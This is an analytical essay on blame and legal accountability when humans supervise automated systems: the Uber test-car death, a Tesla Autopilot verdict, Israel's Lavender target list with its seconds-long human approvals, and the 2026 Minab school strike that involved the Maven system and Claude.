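Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance down lasted from six seconds until about one second before impact. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data ruled this out.

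Her lawyers later said she was instead reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). No trial tested this. If it was true, Uber's way of communicating with staff contributed to the distraction, although she still was not watching the road.

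The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The street lights were bright enough to see her by, and nothing blocked the view. Vasquez had working brakes and three weeks' training, and she had driven the route 73 times. She therefore had the power to prevent the death, and she could have known of the danger if she had looked.

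The job was still demanding, because a driver had to brake at least 2.1 seconds before impact to stop before reaching Herzberg. That was 0.9 seconds before the software identified an emergency, so the driver had to recognise the danger without any warning from the system. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect this of Vasquez or anyone else.

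The board concluded, as Hawley did in his work on Patriot crews, that people are poor at monitoring automation, and it called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency explains only part of her conduct. Anyone's attention may drift on a 73rd lap, but she chose to stream a show, and she knew that Uber banned phone use.

### What Uber did

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other logged what the software did. In autumn 2017 the company removed the second person and had the driver do the logging on a tablet. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that the programme's leaders told operators to "crush miles". An employee who trained the operators recalled that his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change. Uber says cost was not a factor. Two operators Uber had fired for taking photographs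 told the magazine they would not have done so with a colleague beside them.

Every car had a camera pointed at the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. Uber therefore knew that the problem went beyond one careless employee. The board found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance.

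Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that safety drivers lacked proper training (Fortune, 2018). He also asked the company to restore the second operator and shrink the fleet. The unit had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no safety experience.

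The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency, and attributed all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture". Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state had let companies test cars with a person inside without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan.

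Visual Expert, a site that analyses human perception in accidents, objects that the board's statement of probable cause contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The objection has some merit, because a reader who sees only the probable cause will take it as a ranking of blame. But the board's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign fault. It could consistently find that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash and that Uber should have expected an inattentive one.

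When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it made two changes that required no technical breakthrough. It went back to putting two people in each car, and it installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Who answered in law

Tempe is in Maricopa County, which had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. The case therefore went to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons and did not discuss individual managers or engineers. She returned the case to Maricopa County and advised finding out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

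Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme, according to Fortune (2019). In September 2020, Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

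| Party | What it controlled | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Whether she watched the road and braked | Homicide charge, guilty plea to a lesser offence, three years' probation |
| Uber | Software, emergency braking, staffing, supervision, and the speed and amount of testing | No criminal charge, a settlement with the family, suspension of its testing in Arizona |
| Arizona | Whether companies could test, and on what conditions | Criticism from the safety board, without legal force |

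Uber controlled far more of what led to the death than Vasquez did, yet only she was convicted of a crime. Several different decisions by Uber would probably have saved Herzberg, such as keeping the Volvo's automatic braking on or leaving a second person in the car. Vasquez controlled one safeguard, and she had to provide it under conditions Uber set.

Elish's label "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez only in part. She deserved some blame, and it is hard to show that blaming her shifted blame away from Uber. Polk cleared Uber eighteen months before prosecutors charged Vasquez, so the conviction cannot have been the reason for clearing the company. The conviction also did not hide Uber's failings, which the safety board set out at length and the press reported.

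But Uber never had to defend its conduct at trial. The settlement resolved the family's claim, Polk's decision ended the criminal inquiry into the company, and Vasquez's plea avoided a trial in which her lawyers could have presented Uber's choices to a jury. The safety board's report could not substitute for a trial, because federal law bars its use in lawsuits for damages. The prosecutor was right that watching the road was Vasquez's job, but that does not clear Uber. A court could have convicted both of them or found that only Vasquez had broken the law. Without Polk's reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether the evidence against Uber was weak or the law did not cover its conduct.

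### The divided verdict against Tesla

A civil jury in Miami weighed a driver's fault against a company's. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must stay alert. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

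On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026) and 67% to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages for the victims' losses and $200 million in punitive damages.

This outcome was possible partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, whereas a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty. The car's design also mattered under product-liability law. In Florida, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in reasonably foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A driver's inattention is a foreseeable risk, so it can count against the designer as well as the driver. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot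 on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane.

The jury also heard how Tesla had promoted the system. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that even the name Autopilot misled people. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the ruling that sent the case to trial mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, later shown to be staged, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had promoted the car by presenting the driver as a formality, but after the verdict its lawyers said the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

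In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in July, makes the fullest case for Tesla. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and warns that companies will leave out helpful technology if including some of it makes them liable for not including more.

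The point about the accelerator is a good reason to give McGee most of the blame, as the jury did. The claim that nobody expected such features in 2019 is weaker. After a Tesla driver died using Autopilot in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention, so the danger was well known even if such features were rare. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's larger share of the blame does not show that Tesla did nothing worth punishing.

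Uber had more control over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee. It hired and trained her, chose her route, removed her colleague and had a camera pointed at her face. A jury that gave Tesla a third of the responsibility might well have given Uber more, although Arizona law and the evidence at a trial could have led to a different result.

Few such cases reach a jury. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in the Florida case, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, but it has since settled others. One was a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge in that case had called the name Autopilot misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*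 (2026). Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury will decide its share of the fault.

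## Israel's Lavender target list and approvals in seconds

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash because they had the car's data and video of the driver. Nobody outside the Israeli military has such a record for Lavender, software the military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Most public information about how officers checked the people Lavender marked comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the military denies much of it. These officers said a human approved each target, often in about 20 seconds.

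### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war. The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find out where he lived and confirm that he was there. After 7 October the army extended these home bombings to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It did not know who most of the junior members were, and it used Lavender to identify them.

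The officers said that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak explains that the method is called positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a much larger population whose status is unknown. It finds patterns that the confirmed militants share in data such as phone locations, contacts, payments and family ties, then scores everyone else by how closely they match those patterns. A high score therefore means that someone's data resembles that of known militants, which might also be true of a militant's brother or a police officer.

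A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, lists features that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. In a war, many civilians lose their phones and flee their homes, so these features become less informative when the army relies on them.

Four of the six officers said the list reached about 37,000 people at one stage. B., a senior officer, said the number kept changing with the threshold. One per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents is 23,000 people, so a small change in the threshold could add thousands of names.

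About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the list wholesale. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true number may have been higher, because affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, is looser than membership of its military wing, and one source said that the training data included civil defence workers. B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people at a lower threshold. The 90% figure would probably not hold for those people.

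Officers checked a name only by confirming that the person was male, for instance from his voice. The militant groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably an error. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". He said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check could not catch those mistakes, because the person with the phone was also male.

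Other software then alerted officers when the marked man entered his family's home, and the army bombed the house, usually at night. The army separately examined the expected harm to civilians, but two officers said that in the first weeks it permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

### What the military says

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. Under their procedures, a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the military advantage and the expected civilian harm in that case. A person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack. The IDF call it "completely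 false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that the military uses them unlawfully.

Part of this denial doesn't address the officers' main charge, which is that human approval of the strikes was almost meaningless. The requirement that analysts make their own examination does contradict the officers, but the statement describes only what the rules require. It doesn't give the time analysts spent on each name, the number of names they rejected or the rules that applied in October 2023. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored the rules or commanders waived them.

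| Claim | Evidence for it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software scored people by their likeness to known militants | Anonymous officers, and a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200 about such a system | It uses no AI that predicts whether someone is a militant |
| The list reached 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | The database is not a list of people confirmed as targets |
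| Staff found 10% of a sample to be wrong | Anonymous officers | It verifies the data regularly; it gives no error rate |
| Officers checked only the target's sex | Anonymous officers; the figure of 20 seconds comes from B. | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two anonymous officers | It assesses every strike individually |

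The military's denial looks weakest on the first row. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* quotes the military's statement that it has no AI system for identifying militants. But a year earlier, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", had described such a system while speaking at Tel Aviv University. He said "We rank the results and determine the threshold" and added that people made the final decisions.

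The claims about the quality of review have no such support. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts, while UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the database under his own name. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two to save munitions. But the army reportedly approved wholesale use of the list only about two weeks into the war, and another officer said the army began targeting everyone on it some weeks later.

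Defenders of the military have also suggested that the quick check was only a first step. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) relays an argument by Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who write on the law of war, that a fuller review follows in a "target room". Such a review would answer much of the criticism if it happened. But two of Abraham's sources, A. and B., who said they had served in a target operation room, described fixed allowances for civilian deaths there instead of case-by-case judgment.

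### What has come out since 2024

Later work has added more detail than independent confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender and three other tools, partly using material the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. It found that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Rehak's account of the data behind Lavender cites journalists' investigations, including Abraham's. Several analyses that seem separate therefore rely largely on the same few interviews.

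The most important new testimony is in the documentary *NAZA*, which opened at the Venice film festival in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, all anonymous and most of them intelligence officers. Abraham had published some of their testimony in earlier reports, so the 24 cannot simply be added to the six.

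One officer in the film describes hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home, because he could hear a television, a prayer or a crying baby, and cleared the strike anyway. If his account is accurate, he had the information he needed, so it would be fair to blame him as well as those who set the policy. Within the same campaign, "a human approved it" can therefore describe the failure of someone who knew too little to make a judgment or the very different failure of someone who knew exactly what would happen.

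### How a required output fixes the quality of review

The total review time for a list is the number of names multiplied by the time spent on each. The table applies this to the reported 37,000 names, although officers may not have reviewed all of them and the army did not bomb all of them. The last column assumes reviewers work ten hours a day.

| Time per name | Hours for 37,000 names | Reviewers needed to finish in two weeks |
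|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 23 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 133 |

Turned round, the same sum gives the time available for each name:

time per name = (reviewers × hours each works) ÷ names required

If a commander assigns two reviewers to the list and wants it finished in two weeks, they will have about 27 seconds for each name. The staffing and deadline set this limit, however skilled and conscientious the reviewers are. They can spend longer on one name only by hurrying another or missing the deadline. The same calculation applies to any campaign with a fixed tempo, including the American strikes on Iran in 2026.

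Israel's leaders demanded more targets in Gaza. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Thirty-five days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

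Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. His own anecdote gives some reason to doubt this, because in it Netanyahu says he does not care about targets and wants buildings brought down. A government with that aim might have bombed as heavily with a worse target list. The anecdote better supports a narrower point, that political leaders wanted more strikes than the existing review process could supply.

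The figures also suggest that a large intelligence service could have staffed reviews of half an hour instead of 20 seconds. The 15,000 targets included buildings and people found by other means, but even if every one had needed a half-hour review, the work would have taken about 214 hours a day, or 22 people on ten-hour shifts. Finding enough Arabic-speaking analysts with the right clearance may have been hard, and half an hour may still be too short to establish that somebody is a militant.

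One of Abraham's sources defended the choice not to spend more time checking targets. He said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and that it isn't worth using manpower on a junior militant. Delay can be dangerous, since a militant left alive may kill soldiers. But the officers also said that the army used unguided bombs on these men because they were too unimportant for expensive guided ones. If they were such minor threats, it is hard to argue that killing them was too urgent to allow a half-hour check.

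Unlike the Patriot crews, who had about a minute because they believed a missile was approaching, officers had no such deadline for deciding whether a man belonged to Hamas. He might be at home only briefly, but they could have checked his identity before they began to track him.

### The five conditions

The officers said they did not have time for substantive oversight. They also lacked information, because the army didn't require them to look at the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone, and the one fact they checked, the target's sex, had almost no bearing on whether he was a civilian. They more plausibly had the necessary skill, since they were intelligence officers and some had presumably built cases against targets without Lavender, but checking someone's sex made no use of that experience.

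Reviewers could reject a woman, but sources said they were asked to treat Lavender's selection of a man essentially as an order. Adding targets was easier than rejecting them. One officer said he put about 1,200 new targets into the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

The officers worked under pressure. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. He gave this loss as a reason to trust the software more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for using software to restrain angry people, but the officers describe using it to give them more targets.

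The military says that analysts have the information and authority they need, and that two more people must agree before a strike. It could settle much of the dispute by releasing records, with names and sources removed, of when each analyst opened a file, what they looked at and when they approved it. Thousands of approvals 20 seconds apart would confirm B.'s account, while long intervals with many rejections would refute it.

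Without such records, the military's defence exposes its own analysts to blame. If the rules required an independent examination, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name broke them. An inquiry that compared only his conduct with the rules would find him at fault, even if his superiors had set a pace that made compliance impossible, and the analysts would become a moral crumple zone.

### Why criminal law may reach no one

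War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An officer who approves a strike on a civilian he believes is a militant has made a mistake of fact and does not intend to attack a civilian.

But that officer also knew the error rate. Suppose he approves 24 names in a day and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 24 are right is 0.9^24, or about 8%. So he can believe that each man is probably a militant and still be 92% sure that at least one is not. Criminal liability usually depends on what he believed about a particular attack, so his belief about each man protects him. The people who approved the whole list were in a different position, because with thousands of names they could be practically certain that some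 were civilians.

Courts disagree about whether knowingly taking such a risk is enough. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), cites a 2008 decision in which the International Criminal Court required direct intent, meaning that the attacker aimed at civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held in 2003 that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, was enough. That case was against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo.

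Recklessness seems the better standard for a known error rate. If practical certainty that somebody will die by mistake counted as intent, every general in a long war would be a criminal, because all armies know that some of their strikes will hit the wrong people. Recklessness also depends on whether the risk was justified, and that depends partly on how easily the army could have reduced it. If half-hour reviews had caught half of the 3,700 errors, they would have taken 1,850 people off the list and required about 18,300 more hours than the 20-second checks, or about ten hours for each person removed. The law of war separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and ten hours of work is a reasonable amount to require to avoid bombing the wrong man's home.

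Civilians killed beside the target raise a different legal problem, because officers expected those deaths. The crime is launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who knew that ten relatives were in the house cannot plead ignorance of the facts, but he can say that his superiors had fixed the permitted number and that the army's lawyers had approved it, as A. said they had. The phrase "clearly excessive" is also vague enough to make conviction difficult.

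### Heller and Bo on whether the gap is new

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons make too much of such gaps in responsibility. Bo summarises his 2023 article as arguing that human warfare already causes many deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, such as when a reliable missile malfunctions or a soldier attacks a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank. On this view, the gaps should worry us only if autonomous weapons make them larger. Heller expects them to make the gaps smaller, because machines should misidentify targets less often than people who are frightened, biased or angry.

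He is right to insist on the comparison. Nobody has published the error rate for human analysts working under the same conditions, and it could be worse than 10%, even though 10% sounds terrible. B.'s remark about bereaved soldiers also gives his argument some support.

But an error rate per strike leaves out the number of strikes. Suppose analysts working in the old way produced 500 targets and got 20% wrong, mistakenly endangering 100 people. Software with half that error rate that produced 37,000 names would mistakenly endanger 3,700. By Heller's own test, the gap would be larger, even though each decision was better. The tank example also fits poorly, because the soldier who fires on the wrong vehicle believes something false, whereas the commander who adopts a list after seeing the sample knows how often it will be wrong.

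Bo first replies that the existing gap is not inevitable. It persists because the law mainly targets intended harm, governments have little will to pursue unintended harm, and people assume that mistakes are part of war. She quotes the scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The person who prepares the target blames the commander's demands, and the commander blames the intelligence. Lavender fits this description well, and by the officers' account, the errors resulted from an identifiable decision to approve the use of the list without further checks.

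Her second reply is that human and machine errors can't be counted separately and compared, because programmers choose the training data, software shapes what officers see, and officers' choices change the results. Using civil defence workers as examples of militants was a human error that Lavender then repeated across the population. This is a sound objection to comparing human with machine accuracy, but it also makes it harder for critics to show that AI has widened the gap. Bo acknowledges that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

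Bo expects criminal law to adapt by giving more weight to foreseeable risk and failures to supervise. But when she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, and judges may be reluctant to stretch offences written for intended harm. Prosecuting failures to supervise could also put the blame back on the officer who had 20 seconds to approve a target, unless courts ask who decided that 20 seconds was enough. Heller therefore describes the current law more accurately, though Bo makes the better argument about whether to accept it.

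### How far command responsibility helps

The usual answer to these difficulties is the doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander can be convicted for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, and a commander who had seen the sample results and knew the pace of approvals might well meet it.

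The doctrine, however, requires a crime by a subordinate. If the officer who approved the strike honestly thought the target was a militant, he may not have committed a crime, in which case his commander did not fail to prevent one. Lavender cannot count as the subordinate instead, because software cannot commit a crime. *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, an article by Alessandra Spadaro that Bo cites, addresses this subject. The less an officer knows, the safer he and his commander are from prosecution, so an army that keeps its reviewers ignorant may reduce its commanders' legal exposure, whether or not it intends to.

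Command responsibility works better in cases like that of the officer in *NAZA* who could hear the families. If he knowingly approved a clearly excessive attack, he committed a crime, and superiors who knew and did nothing could also be liable.

Prosecutors can also charge a commander directly. The Rome Statute covers someone who orders a crime, and someone who commits one through another person, even if that person is innocent. A commander who deliberately used unwitting officers to kill civilians could be convicted on this basis. But the prosecutor would have to prove the commander's own intent and could not rely on the "should have known" standard. A commander who wanted to kill militants and accepted that one in ten would be someone else may avoid conviction whether charged directly or under the "should have known" standard.

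## The 2026 Minab school strike and the claim that a human made the final call

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab while children were inside. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The building was in the US military's target records, and the military had roughly ten years to notice that it had become a school, far longer than the 20 or so seconds that the officers who described Lavender said they had to check a name. The software the military used to plan its strikes included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that a human had made the final decision.

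### The strike and the dead

According to the Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached the school, staff telephoned parents to collect their children, and many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. A surviving teacher put the first impact at about 11:16, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45 and counts three missiles, whereas Airwars counts at least two. Experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk, a ship-launched cruise missile that no country in the war other than the US is known to have.

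Early death tolls were higher than later ones. Iranian state media eventually reported 168 deaths, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* includes the latter figure, and members of Congress still use it. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official count to 156, including 120 students. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and gives 168 as its upper limit. Its count is the most reliable because researchers looked for independent sources for each name.

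### An outdated record

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down and the building gained three entrances for the public. It also acquired pink and blue walls and markings for a sports pitch on its tarmac. Satellite images described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that the separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017.

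The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military's target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on that label when they set the coordinates. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database behind the label dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and that its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

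In 2019 one analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The US government had held the correct information for nearly seven years before the strike, but a US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

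There had been other warnings. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, says it was well known there that the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites were out of date. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

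Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff who might have acted on such warnings. In a letter released by Rep. Crow's office (2026), members of Congress told him that Central Command's civilian-harm staff had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one, and that the Center had shrunk from more than thirty people to seven. Bryant says the cuts stopped the Center's work on the no-strike lists. One former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of these changes and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That explains only part of it, since the school had been open for years before the cuts and the larger staff had not corrected the record either.

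### From the database to the launch

The US military calls a naval base a deliberate target, meaning that planners choose it in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual process, based on interviews with former military officials. Central Command keeps a target list built up over decades, military lawyers examine it, and reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The table combines his account with those of Just Security and The Decoder.

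| Step | Who could have caught the error | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target record | Defense Intelligence Agency analysts | The 2019 note or a recent satellite image |
| No-strike list | Civilian-harm staff | Enough people to keep the list current |
| Target development | Central Command's targeting officers | A recent image or an internet search |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | Intelligence staff | A request to carry it out |
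| Legal review | Military lawyers | Evidence from outside the target file |
| Final review | Staff checking the list before the strike | Old and new images to compare |
| Approval | The commander | Proof that somebody had made the earlier checks |
| Launch | The ship's crew | Knowledge of what stood at the coordinates, which a crew would probably lack |

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that vetting on the first day of a campaign.

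Even if everyone did their part, the multiple checks gave less protection than they seem to. Suppose four reviewers each have a one-in-five chance of failing to notice that a target is a school. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it only once in 625 cases (0.2^4 = 0.0016). But if they all rely on the same database entry and it is wrong, all four will miss the school nearly every time. Just Security makes this point about the lawyers, whose review could not have exposed the error if it relied on the same outdated label. Matching radar readings similarly misled the Patriot operators who killed Nathan White.

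Reviewers who noticed something odd would normally request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. At Minab, according to Albergotti, they had little reason to doubt the record unless they had already compared the images. Automatic comparison for every fixed target would have avoided this problem, which is a reason for more automation. Some targeting experts also want more automation, with software checking target lists against public services such as Google Maps.

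Accounts differ on whether anyone had time to reconsider between the first missile and the second. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars said that after the first impact, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. This suggests a gap of some minutes. But the surviving teacher said less than a minute passed. If she is right, the second missile was already in the air and a review between the two was impossible.

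### What Maven did, and what nobody outside knows

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture. Its users can pick a target, match it with a weapon and plan the attack. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to sort drone footage. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it now has more than 100,000 users.

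Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, but reports differ on its role. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. A model that summarises a file can repeat an error in it, and if the model also ranks targets, it may move a mistaken one up the list.

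*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Shanahan replied to this kind of claim at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

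The pace is weaker evidence about the school than it first appears. Lavender's reviewers were calculated to have had seconds for each name, but the same calculation doesn't work for the base at Minab, which had probably been on a target list for years. The relevant facts are how long staff had to finalise the list once the order to attack came, and whether they spent any of that time on this site.

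Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed. In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, relays the inquiry's findings. Investigators listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. The newsletter's headline overstates AI's role, which the text describes as only one of several causes.

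The two accounts are compatible. Maven could have played no part in choosing the school and still have made the staff less careful, if they believed it would catch old data. That would be a form of automation bias in which people relied on the absence of a warning rather than on a recommendation. According to The Decoder, some officials already described overreliance on the technology with the phrase "The computer said to do this."

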